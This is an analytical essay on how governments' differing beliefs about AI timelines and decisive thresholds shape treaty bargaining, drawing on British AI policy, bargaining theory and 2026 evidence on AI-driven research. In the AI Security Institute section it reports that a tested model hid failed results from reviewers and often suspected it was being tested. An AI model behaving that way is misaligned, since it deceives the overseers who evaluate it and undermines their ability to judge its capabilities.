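Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, which also led to the International AI Safety Report. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. They recognised that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and called it "especially urgent" to understand and address the risks. But they accepted no limits on AI, so governments with very different timelines could sign without giving anything up. Their agreement is therefore little evidence that mismatched timelines would be harmless in talks on a binding treaty.

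Sunak himself had said in a speech the week before that people might lose control of a superintelligence in extreme and very unlikely cases, and that some experts thought this would never happen. He told the public not to lose sleep over it and said that Britain would not rush to regulate. He was preparing for a remote danger, which does not imply a short timeline.

At about the same time, the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030. In "AI Disappoints", progress is slow and investors lose interest. In "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", a company releases a system it calls AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim. The other three scenarios involve powerful but unpredictable models, widespread job losses, and misuse of AI by many groups.

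The office did not say how likely each scenario was. Like Biden's memorandum, the scenarios therefore suit officials with very different timelines, but they give a foreign negotiator no British estimate to compare with their own.

### Growth first

Labour took office under Keir Starmer in July 2024 and promised legislation for the developers of the most powerful models. Its first major AI document, the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, was about economic growth instead. Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, wrote the plan, and the government agreed to take forward all 50 of his recommendations.

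The plan comes closer than the other British documents to a dated forecast. Clifford noted that developers had trained the leading models of 2024 with 10,000 times as much computing power as those of 2019, or about 6.3 times more each year. He thought a similar increase was likely by 2029, and expected AI to be "a dominant factor in economic performance and national security" by then if progress continued at the same rate. This is not a forecast of decisive AI, because AI could dominate every country's defence planning without giving any of them a lasting advantage.

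Ministers mainly concluded that Britain should build and use more AI. In *Peter Kyle's Mansion House speech 2025*, the technology secretary recalled how the Soviet Union fell behind by copying American chips, and urged Britain to "think like the US". Kanishka Narayan, who later became minister for AI, argued in *Minister Narayan AI speech at Founders Forum* that Britain needed to own more technology before it could demand more influence over it. The *Deputy Prime Minister speech at the OpenAI Frontiers conference* expressed hope that AI could renew the British state within 15 years, possibly sooner. Like China's AI Plus targets, this timeframe is for using AI and does not depend on AGI.

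Meanwhile the promised bill was delayed. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness told a committee that the government had described the bill as being about "tomorrow's models, not today's". Ministers seem to have thought that the main danger lay in the future, but the phrase does not indicate how far off. As late as April 2026, Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, was urging the government, scientists and company founders to seize the opportunities of AI, according to the technology department's statement *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (DSIT, 2026).

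### What the AI Security Institute measures

Sunak founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models, and Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, the Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. It measured length by the time a human expert would need. It also tested some of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, and found that success rates had risen from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025.

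To turn such a trend into an AI timeline, a government has to decide what level of capability matters. If models can complete tasks that take an expert eight hours, and this length doubles every eight months, they would reach tasks lasting a working month (160 hours) after about 4.3 doublings, or 35 months, and tasks lasting a working year (2,000 hours) after about eight doublings, or 64 months. Two governments could accept the same measurements and still name dates more than two years apart, because one thinks a month-long hacking operation would be decisive and the other thinks only a year-long one would be.

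The Institute's latest evidence is about how far AI has taken over AI research. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, briefed the prime minister on November 29, 2026, in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports from the letter that AI led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), for every day they worked, OpenAI's researchers each directed nearly six working days of work by AI agents, up from half a day at the start of the year. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated from internal company data that this use of AI was making models improve about twice as fast.

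An acceleration like this could create a mismatch by itself. Suppose two governments agree that decisive AI is ten years away at the old rate of progress. If only one knows that the rate has doubled and expects the new rate to last, it will expect decisive AI in five years. By publishing the letter, Britain gave other governments some of the information behind its assessment, although Beijing still cannot inspect the companies' records.

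The Institute's tests also have limits. Faisal reports that when the Institute evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model hid failed results from reviewers and suspected in 85 percent of runs that it was being tested. If models behave differently during tests, even a well-funded government agency could misjudge their capabilities.

### Burnham's tipping point

Burnham, also from Labour, replaced Starmer in July 2026. Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that, as Burnham prepared to take office, he and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself. By September, Burnham was promising to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to broker a global agreement on AI, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026).

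His government was still cautious when a member of the House of Lords asked that month about the dangers of superintelligence. In the reply, published as UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lord Wood acknowledged that rapidly advancing AI brought "serious risks". He gave no date for superintelligence and said existing regulators would oversee most AI systems.

Burnham went much further on November 30, when he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament who question the prime minister. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he warned that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point" as AI moved towards improving itself without human control. He also said models were advancing much faster than anyone had expected, which implies that his advisers' timelines had shortened.

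The Institute's directors were less certain than Burnham's language suggested. They believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but said they "remain highly uncertain". They were also unsure whether AI could ever build better AI without human involvement. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which Burnham reads out these passages and then adds that the prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months". *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes that phrase to the letter. A foreign official relying on the news report could therefore mistake the prime minister's judgement for the Institute's.

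Burnham's tipping point is also different from decisive AI. If several companies in several countries reached self-improving AI within weeks of each other, perhaps none would gain a lasting advantage, even if all were in danger of losing control. The clearest official date in the coverage of his warning came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had advised the country to prepare for a narrower threat, an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years.

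Several things may have changed Burnham's mind. He told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. An attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he thought AI tools had enabled, had just forced some of the department's services offline. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and said that people in the AI laboratories were worried and wanted governments to intervene. His warning may be partly based on theirs, so the two should not be counted as independent forecasts.

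### International principles before a British law

Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit in November 2027. He proposed four principles for it:

- People should be able to control AI, tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should check whether developers are managing the risks.
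- AI should serve good purposes, such as medicine, and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

These principles set no limit on how capable AI may become, and none depends on a particular date for AGI. A government that expects nothing dramatic for thirty years could accept incident reporting as ordinary product safety. The compact should therefore be easier to sign than a cap on training compute, but signing would be weak evidence of what a government expects. The third principle could be the most demanding. Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside AI laboratories, where they could see the unreleased models that keep a leader's progress hidden from others.

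British law does not yet require such checks. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published twelve days before Burnham gave evidence, identified ten gaps in the country's safeguards. For example, the government has no legal right to test a model before release and no power to halt its deployment. The AI Security Institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

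In September another parliamentary committee had called for an AI bill and a single regulator, though for different reasons. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) mainly addressed harms such as sexualised deepfakes and the biased profiling of prisoners, so someone who thought AGI was impossible could support its proposals. The government's reply on November 20 emphasised the role of existing regulators.

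When the Liaison Committee asked about a bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government has set no timetable for a bill. It has created a Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham chairs, and budgeted another £500 million for testing models, strengthening cyber defences and protecting public services. Those measures would make sense under a long timeline too, because cyberattacks are already happening.

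Most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, where a British law could not stop them from training a model. A prime minister who expected self-improving AI within two years might therefore put an international agreement ahead of a bill, so the lack of a bill may not mean that ministers doubt a tipping point is near. Waiting for a summit a year away is harder to reconcile with such a short timeline. If METR's estimate is right and the pace holds, AI will advance as much by then as it would have in two years at the old rate. Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait until the summit to act.

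Legislation is a poor guide to what British governments expect, because their warnings have changed much more than the law has. Sunak declined to rush into legislation while describing loss of control as very unlikely. Starmer's government promised legislation but did not deliver it, and Burnham is postponing it while warning of a tipping point.

### Why Britain's view matters

Britain has no leading AI developer of its own. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Britain's agreement to a cap on training compute would, by itself, hardly affect the AI race. Manthorpe treats Britain as the leading "middle power" in AI, and reports that the Trump administration's decision to cut off access to Anthropic's Fable model alarmed AI experts outside the United States.

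Britain can still influence what the two main rivals believe and discuss. It brought both to Bletchley, and it will have considerable influence over the G20's agenda as chair in 2027. It also chairs an international network for measuring advanced AI, whose members include the United States and the European Union. The AI Security Institute's budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, which gets roughly $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). British officials may therefore understand some American models better than many officials in Washington do.

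Unlike the leader in the earlier bargaining example, Britain cannot win concessions by overstating its own progress. But it would benefit from limits on a race it has little chance of winning, so it has a reason to make the danger sound close. Both rivals may therefore discount its warnings.

Chinese officials could also reasonably suspect that British assessments serve American interests. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that Burnham, at the United Nations in September, offered Britain as an "honest broker" but also called it "America's closest ally". *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same visit brought news of an AI defence partnership with the United States.

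Washington may be no easier to persuade. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, describes American reservations about the compact and a very tight schedule for overcoming them. Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States at a meeting in Miami on December 14 and 15. Burnham will have to interest Trump in the compact, and Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

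## Whether a government holds one belief about timelines

Even if Burnham wins Trump over, officials and legislators who expect something quite different from AI could still keep the United States out of an agreement. Fearon's model can't represent this, because it treats each state as a single player with one estimate of its chances of winning a war. He acknowledges the simplification in the first footnote of his 1995 article, where he suggests "rational unitary-actor explanations" as a more accurate label for his subject. He also leaves out the possibility that leaders benefit from wars while their citizens suffer the harm, though he thinks this is very important in practice.

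### Agencies with their own estimates

Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls the single-player view Model I. Under it, a nation has one set of goals and "a single estimate of the consequences" of each option. In his first alternative, Model II, a government's actions are the output of large organisations following their routines. In his second, Model III, they result from bargaining among officials who want different things. Allison points out that someone who sees only the moves of a chess game will assume that one person is making them, even if several people each control some of the pieces.

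Allison's test case is October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favoured a "surgical" air strike on the missiles alone. An Air Force general told Kennedy that such a strike could be no more than 90 percent effective. According to Allison, that figure was not based on careful study. Air Force planners had classed the missiles as mobile and concluded that only extensive bombing would be enough. Civilian experts later worked out that moving the missiles took six days, but by then Kennedy had chosen a naval blockade.

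Kennedy therefore got his belief about what was possible from the Air Force, and it suited the plan the Air Force preferred. A leader's beliefs about AI timelines may likewise depend on who briefs them. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo in 2025, expects AGI to come by the slower route through robots.

Kennedy also ordered the Navy to move the blockade closer to Cuba, to give Soviet leaders more time to think. Allison infers from the position of the first ship the Navy boarded that the blockade had not moved, though he admits his reconstruction is somewhat speculative. Carrying out an AI treaty would involve many such orders, for instance to the officials who decide which data centres foreign inspectors may enter.

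Bendor and Hammond (1992) argue in *Rethinking Allison's Models* that Models II and III overlap and that Model I is too simple because it ignores uncertainty. They also note that officials with identical goals can struggle to coordinate when they see different evidence. Officials can therefore disagree about timelines without political motives. One who tests unreleased models and another who studies factory output might both want the best for their country but expect AGI to arrive a decade apart.

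### Splits in three capitals

Reports from Washington in the autumn of 2026 fit Model III well. On September 13 Trump blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warnings that AI was moving too fast, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Three days later his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States was open to discussing shared risks with China, as Curi and Caputo reported in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (2026). Senior officials had meanwhile been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026).

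By November the argument was public. Political Wire's *Trump Divide On China Policy Breaks Into Public View* (2026) quotes The New York Times describing the administration as "openly divided" over how hard to pressure China on AI technology. Kommersant's *WSJ* (2026), a Russian summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a months-long dispute over China's access to Nvidia's chips, in which Bessent accused the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, of inaction.

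These reports are good evidence of a split over policy but only indirect evidence of a split over timelines. An official who wants tighter chip controls may expect decisive AI soon, or may simply distrust China.

Outsiders see much less of the arguments in Beijing. The planning agency, the internet regulator and the ministry of state security emphasise different aspects of AI. Their officials may disagree about when it will become dangerous, or each body may just be writing about its own job, as Model II would predict, in which case all of them could privately expect AGI in the same year.

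In London, Burnham sounds surer of the danger than the directors of the AI Security Institute. The two positions are compatible, since a prime minister can decide to act on a danger that his experts consider only possible.

### Three agencies and an inconsistent vote

A government could try to settle its timeline by asking its agencies to vote. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, show how this can go wrong, using the example of three judges who must decide whether someone broke a valid contract. The same problem can arise when three agencies agree that AI will be decisive by 2035 if and only if AGI arrives by then and brings lasting dominance.

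| | Will AGI arrive by 2035? | Would AGI bring lasting dominance? | Will AI be decisive by 2035? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency | Yes | No | No |
| Defence ministry | No | Yes | No |
| Science ministry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agency's beliefs are consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Whoever decides what the agencies vote on therefore determines the official forecast, which is a short timeline if they vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion, and a long one if they vote only on the conclusion.

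List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group answers if it accepts every consistent combination of members' views, counts all members equally and applies the same rule to each question. The conflict can also arise across separate decisions. A government might accept the first premise in an AI strategy in March and the second in a defence review in June, and its treaty team might then reject the conclusion in September.

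*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) shows that the inconsistency disappears if the members can be arranged in a single order so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side and all those who say no are on the other. Agencies that ranged neatly from AI sceptics to AI enthusiasts would meet this condition. The three in the table do not, because the intelligence agency is sceptical about dominance while the defence ministry is sceptical about the date.

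The proof covers yes-or-no answers, whereas a timeline is a set of probabilities. Using probabilities makes the problem milder but does not remove it. Suppose the agencies put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 90, 10 and 80 percent, and the chance that it would then bring dominance at 10, 90 and 80 percent. Averaging each set gives 60 percent for both, which multiply to a 36 percent chance of decisive AI. But multiplying each agency's two estimates first gives 9, 9 and 64 percent, which average about 27 percent, so two fair summaries of the same opinions differ by nine percentage points.

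### Counting only the leader

A deflationary view avoids these puzzles by treating whatever a state's leader acts on as the state's belief. This has some appeal for AI, because Trump, Xi and Burnham can each decide whether serious talks begin. It also gives consistent answers whenever the leader's own answers are consistent, since it no longer counts everyone's beliefs equally.

But Kennedy's case shows that explaining a leader's belief means looking at the agencies again. A leader may also have no settled belief, as Trump's changing remarks in the autumn of 2026 suggest. And a leader can sign an agreement, but other people have to approve it and carry it out.

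### Approval at home

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. A leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and with domestic legislators, agencies and interest groups at another. A government's win-set is the set of deals that could win domestic approval. Two governments can agree only if their win-sets overlap.

The earlier example of a leader and a follower shows how a faction with a different timeline can affect an agreement. The two states divide 100 units, and the leading state will accept no less than 40 + 40q, where q is the chance of decisive AI within ten years. If the follower puts q at 0.2, it can concede at most 68. Suppose the leading state's president also puts q at 0.2, but a treaty needs 67 of 100 votes in its senate. Sixty senators share the president's estimate, so the treaty needs votes from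 at least seven of the other 40.

| Estimate of q among the other 40 senators | Least share the senate will approve | Width of the bargaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 48 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 64 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 72 | No deal |

In the last row, the two negotiators have the same timelines but still fail because of people outside the negotiations. If only 30 senators held the higher estimate, the president could ignore them.

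The middle row shows how a divided legislature can help the leading state, because the only deals left give it at least 64 units instead of 48. Putnam notes that American negotiators used this advantage in the Panama Canal talks by warning Panama that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. A follower that hears such a warning has to guess whether it is true, so domestic opinion becomes another kind of private information.

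Belief in a short timeline can also lead a faction to favour a deal. Senators who expected decisive AI soon would accept worse terms than their colleagues if they also feared a large enough loss from racing. The senators who doubted short timelines would then be the ones to block the treaty.

Putnam's idea of ratification includes other kinds of approval besides formal votes. Japan's military, for example, had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty in 1930. Xi does not need the votes of an opposition party, but a cap on training compute would need cooperation from the ministries and companies that run China's data centres. Any of them could weaken the cap by acting slowly.

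Division within a government sometimes makes agreement easier. Putnam's main example is the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. In each country, a minority of officials already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and the foreign pressure helped them prevail. A Chinese regulator who wanted compulsory incident reporting might likewise welcome an American demand for it.

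He also gives a voting example, which can be applied to a choice between a training cap and a milder agreement on incident reporting. Suppose 45 percent of voters want the cap and prefer no deal to reporting alone, which they think gives false reassurance. Another 45 percent want reporting and prefer no deal to the cap. The last 10 percent prefer reporting but would accept either. Each agreement beats no deal by 55 to 45, so negotiators can choose either one. If 90 percent held the first view, only the cap could pass. This advantage of divided opinion depends on majority rule. Under the two-thirds rule for American treaties, the divided voters would reject both agreements.

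The US president may currently be harder to convince than some of his party. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers said in September that they took the risks of AI seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). That is far from a coalition that could ratify a deal, and members of Congress were finding little agreement on what to do, as Nix reported in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (2026).

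### When the government changes

An agreement has to remain in force after the leaders who made it leave office. An eight-year treaty signed in 2027 would span the American presidential inaugurations of January 2029 and January 2033. If each inauguration had a 30 percent chance of bringing in a president who saw no reason to stay in the treaty, it would have a 49 percent chance of lasting through both.

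Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government cheats because it benefits, from involuntary defection, in which a leader cannot deliver what he promised. A successor who withdraws because he expects a different AI timeline fits neither category well. He could keep the promise and may break no rule by leaving. Inspectors would not help, since there is no secret breach to find. A new president similarly withdrew the United States from the 2015 Iran agreement, which had never gone to the Senate for ratification as a treaty.

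Broader support at the start gives an agreement some protection. *Hawks, Doves, and Arms Control* (2018) finds that dovish American presidents face a credibility gap when they propose arms reductions, but can overcome it if well-informed legislators endorse the proposal. A president who had long dismissed the dangers of AI might win support for a treaty more easily than one who had always wanted limits.

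Britain has had three prime ministers since the Bletchley summit, and official warnings about AI have grown much stronger. Some of that change probably reflects new evidence, so the next prime minister would not necessarily reverse it. Xi has led China since 2012, which makes sudden changes in official views less frequent there. But any Chinese commitment also depends heavily on his view, and foreigners know little about what his successor would expect.

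### Whether acting as if is enough

A defender of Fearon's model could accept all this and reply that the model works even if a state has no mind, as long as the state's behaviour is consistent enough to fit some belief. Bendor and Hammond similarly describe the classical approach as treating a government as though it were a single actor.

The reply succeeds for a single offer about a single issue. The leading state whose 40 dissenting senators put q at 0.8 behaves exactly like one person who puts it at 0.8, even though the president's estimate differs and the average is 0.44. An analyst who used the average would expect the state to accept about 58 units and would wrongly predict a deal. The model therefore works only if the analyst already knows whose approval is decisive.

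Treating a government as holding one belief works less well when talks link several questions. The three agencies in the voting example might approve inspections justified by the two premises, then refuse a cap because they reject the conclusion. No consistent belief about decisive AI would explain both votes.

A rival can also misread a change in a government's beliefs over time. If an election replaces a president who puts q at 0.2 with one who puts it at 0.8, the leading state's price rises from 48 to 72 without any new evidence about AI. A rival that treated the state as a single actor might conclude that the state's laboratories had made a breakthrough, and speed up its own programme.

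American chip policy shows how easily an analyst can attribute a belief to a government after it has acted. The decisions to allow the H200 sales and later tighten restrictions could have come from a unified government that had come to think decisive AI was more likely, or from a divided cabinet in which different members prevailed at different times. These explanations predict different responses to the next Chinese offer, but an analyst cannot tell from past decisions which one is right.

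Still, treating a government's leadership as a single player may have been reasonable in half of the international crises that Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing studied. Putnam cites their finding that top decision-makers were divided in the other half.

### What a negotiator should try to learn

Instead of asking what China or America thinks about AI, a negotiator could ask more specific questions:

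- Whose approval does the agreement need, formally or in practice?
- When do the people who could block it expect decisive AI, and does that make them want limits or resist them?
- Who writes the forecasts that the leader reads, and from what evidence?
- Which agencies and companies would carry out the agreement, and could they delay it?
- Who is likely to hold these positions when the main obligations fall due?

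For a Chinese negotiator, this means watching the least willing of the 67 senators a treaty would need, and what the Pentagon's committee on advanced AI reports to Congress in January. A British or American negotiator might learn more from finding out which scientists advise the Politburo than from rereading the five-year plan. Chinese officials have the easier task, because American cabinet members disagree openly in newspapers and senators vote in public.

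## The dispute over whether AI has a decisive threshold

A negotiator who asks a foreign official when decisive AI will arrive may hear that no such moment is coming. Trump took the opposite view at the United Nations in September 2026, telling world leaders that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins" (quoted in Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). He gave no date, and the claim that the winner of such a race prevails doesn't depend on when the race ends.

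A government can accept that AGI is close and still think its arrival will not be decisive, so better forecasts of its timing would not settle this dispute.

### How a small lead could become a large one

The main argument for a threshold is that each AI model might speed up work on the next, so whoever had the best model would also do the fastest research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI able to build its own successor is "not inevitable" but could come before most institutions are ready. The speedup might begin well before that point.

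A lead can become more valuable even if it stays the same length. Suppose a follower always reaches the leader's level seven months late. The leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower if AI's ability doubles every 14 months, and about five times as capable if it doubles every three months. The lead would lengthen if only the leader's research sped up. If the leader worked at twice the follower's pace for a year, a seven-month lead would grow to 19 months of the follower's work.

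Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that the United States could preserve the balance of power after falling behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles, but not after falling behind in superintelligence.

A military threshold might not require AGI. OpenAI has published a paper with a scenario in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. By 2040, this would produce as much progress as a century of research at the old pace. Missile submarines protect a country's nuclear deterrent because they are hard to find, so steady progress in sensing could eventually expose a deterrent that had seemed safe.

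### Why others expect gradual change

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that states gain lasting power from general-purpose technologies more by spreading them through the economy than by inventing them first. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States had a broader base of mechanical engineers, made better use of new machinery across its industries, and became the leading economic power.

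Ding's theory does not show which country is ahead in AI. He has argued that China is worse at spreading new technology than at inventing it, whereas Graylin thinks China's strength is putting "good enough" AI to work at scale.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that use lags decades behind invention in safety-critical fields. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that how quickly people and organisations adapt will limit how fast society changes.

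In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Suppose a new drug needs three years of discovery and seven years of trials. Making discovery ten times faster would shorten the total from 10 years to 7.3. To shorten it much further, a country would have to reform its trials.

Armed forces have similar delays. Graylin cites reports that the American military planned recent operations against Iran with a 20-month-old AI model, partly because approving a newer one can take over a year. Suppose a rival's laboratories were seven months behind America's, but its army adopted new models in 12 months. Its troops would be using AI equivalent to the best American models from 19 months earlier, slightly ahead of an American force that took 20 months to adopt new models.

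In the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon also gives practical reasons for doubting that a strike could be decisive. Nobody could test a disarming attack on a nuclear power under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. Fearon worries more that AI will help small groups build weapons of mass destruction, which could happen whether or not any state achieves dominance.

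### When leads grow without a breakthrough

Both camps could be right under different conditions. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models a leader and a follower whose economies differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. On its own, the gap in quality, measured as a logarithm, changes at a rate λx. If λx is −0.15 a year, imitation halves the gap about every 4.6 years. A positive λx represents AI that speeds up its own improvement, and at +0.1 a year the gap doubles about every seven years.

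But a lead can also grow when λx is negative, because using AI widely produces experience that improves it, and better AI spreads more widely. Sytsma finds that if hardware is plentiful, the lead grows when βρ > λxλz, where β is how strongly use improves the technology, ρ is how strongly better technology increases use, and λz is the rate at which a lead in use would change on its own.

Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is only 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows. A country could therefore gain a lasting advantage by deploying AI throughout its factories, even if no model ever improved itself, so gradual diffusion need not keep rivals roughly equal.

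Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. The leader's advantage faded in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96 percent of those cases involved self-improving AI.

Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, which builds self-improvement into about 62 percent of the runs, so these shares are not forecasts. The model also assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour and that nobody loses control of it.

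### Evidence from 2026

The figure Burnham's advisers cited, that AI led 26 percent of Anthropic's research in August, seems to support the threshold view. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026), "leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. None of the work was fully autonomous.

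Anthropic also relied on Claude to make the measurement. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them into categories. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level of automation, so a sceptical government could reasonably want someone else to check the result.

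Writing more code does not necessarily speed up progress by the same amount. Claude was writing 80 percent of Anthropic's production code by June, according to *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's engineers were also shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. But METR estimated, as mentioned earlier, that AI was making models improve only about twice as fast.

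A small experiment gives a similar figure for the difference between two models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models and asked them to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up, but the experiment tested only one task.

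People who believe in a threshold and people who don't could cite the same experiment, because whether progress has suddenly accelerated can depend on how researchers measure it. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts at designing and interpreting experiments on eight AI research problems. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing power as the best expert to reach the same score. By this measure, the best models' efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But their final scores continued to double about every 14.6 months.

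AI did much worse when it had to decide what good research looked like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. They completed all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

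Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were grading. The main model tested, Opus 4.8, is also older than Opus 5.5. But *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found a similar weakness in Fable 5. When asked which of two AI safety research proposals was better, it agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time. Human researchers agreed 77 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. If choosing the right question remains the slow step, automating the other steps will speed up research by only a limited amount.

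The lag between leaders and followers also gives the threshold view little support so far. Graylin puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months in spring 2026, down from an earlier 12 to 14, but gives no source. Finke estimates seven months. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping evasion of chip controls and the copying of American models, though it would benefit from those policies.

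If automated research were already compounding, the leader should be pulling away. But comparisons of released models miss whatever companies keep private. Chinese developers may also be keeping up partly by training on American models' answers, which would become harder if American companies stopped releasing their best models.

AI's effect on whole economies is further from decisive. If two countries started with equal incomes, one would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster per year to have 100 times the other's income after 20 years. American and Chinese growth rates are both in single digits. People who believe in a threshold can reply that such growth would begin only after the threshold is crossed, so today's growth rates cannot disprove their view.

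### Planning for AGI that may arrive unnoticed

In an August 2026 report from CNAS, Jacob Stokes supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists and considers four phases. In the first, the United States and China are both pursuing AGI. In the second, one is on the cusp of it. In the third, only one has it, and in the fourth, both do. Stokes acknowledges that these phases might blur if AGI's emergence is neither discrete nor observable. Washington could then be in the third phase while still planning for the first.

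Stokes identifies five ways that AGI could shift power: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and political effects at home and abroad. These could begin at different times, so a government that expected AGI to be decisive might still disagree with its rival about which change to watch for. He also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, which makes sense only if the country that came second could still catch up.

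In the RAND volume, Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states cannot tell how close their rivals are, so a faster, more open race might be safer. Brundage objects that speed leads companies and countries to neglect safety. Like Katzke and Futerman, he also warns that a state might strike first to protect its nuclear deterrent. If states could see a threshold approaching, they would be less uncertain about their rivals' progress, but this could provoke such a strike.

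### How the dispute affects bargaining

The earlier example of a leader and a follower implies that the dispute does the most harm when the leader believes in the threshold. A follower that doesn't believe in the threshold puts the chance of decisive AI at zero and wants at least 40 of the 100 units, so no deal is possible once the leader puts the chance above 50 percent.

A state that sees no threshold also sees no decisive danger for a cap on training to prevent, so it may suspect that the cap's only purpose is to preserve the leader's advantage. American proposals can reinforce this suspicion. Stokes recommends both opening talks with China about AGI and ensuring that American technology does not aid Chinese AI. Anthropic says a longer American lead would help its engagement with Chinese experts on safety. A Chinese official could read either position as an attempt to hold China back,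 just as an American sceptic could suspect China of proposing limits in order to catch up.

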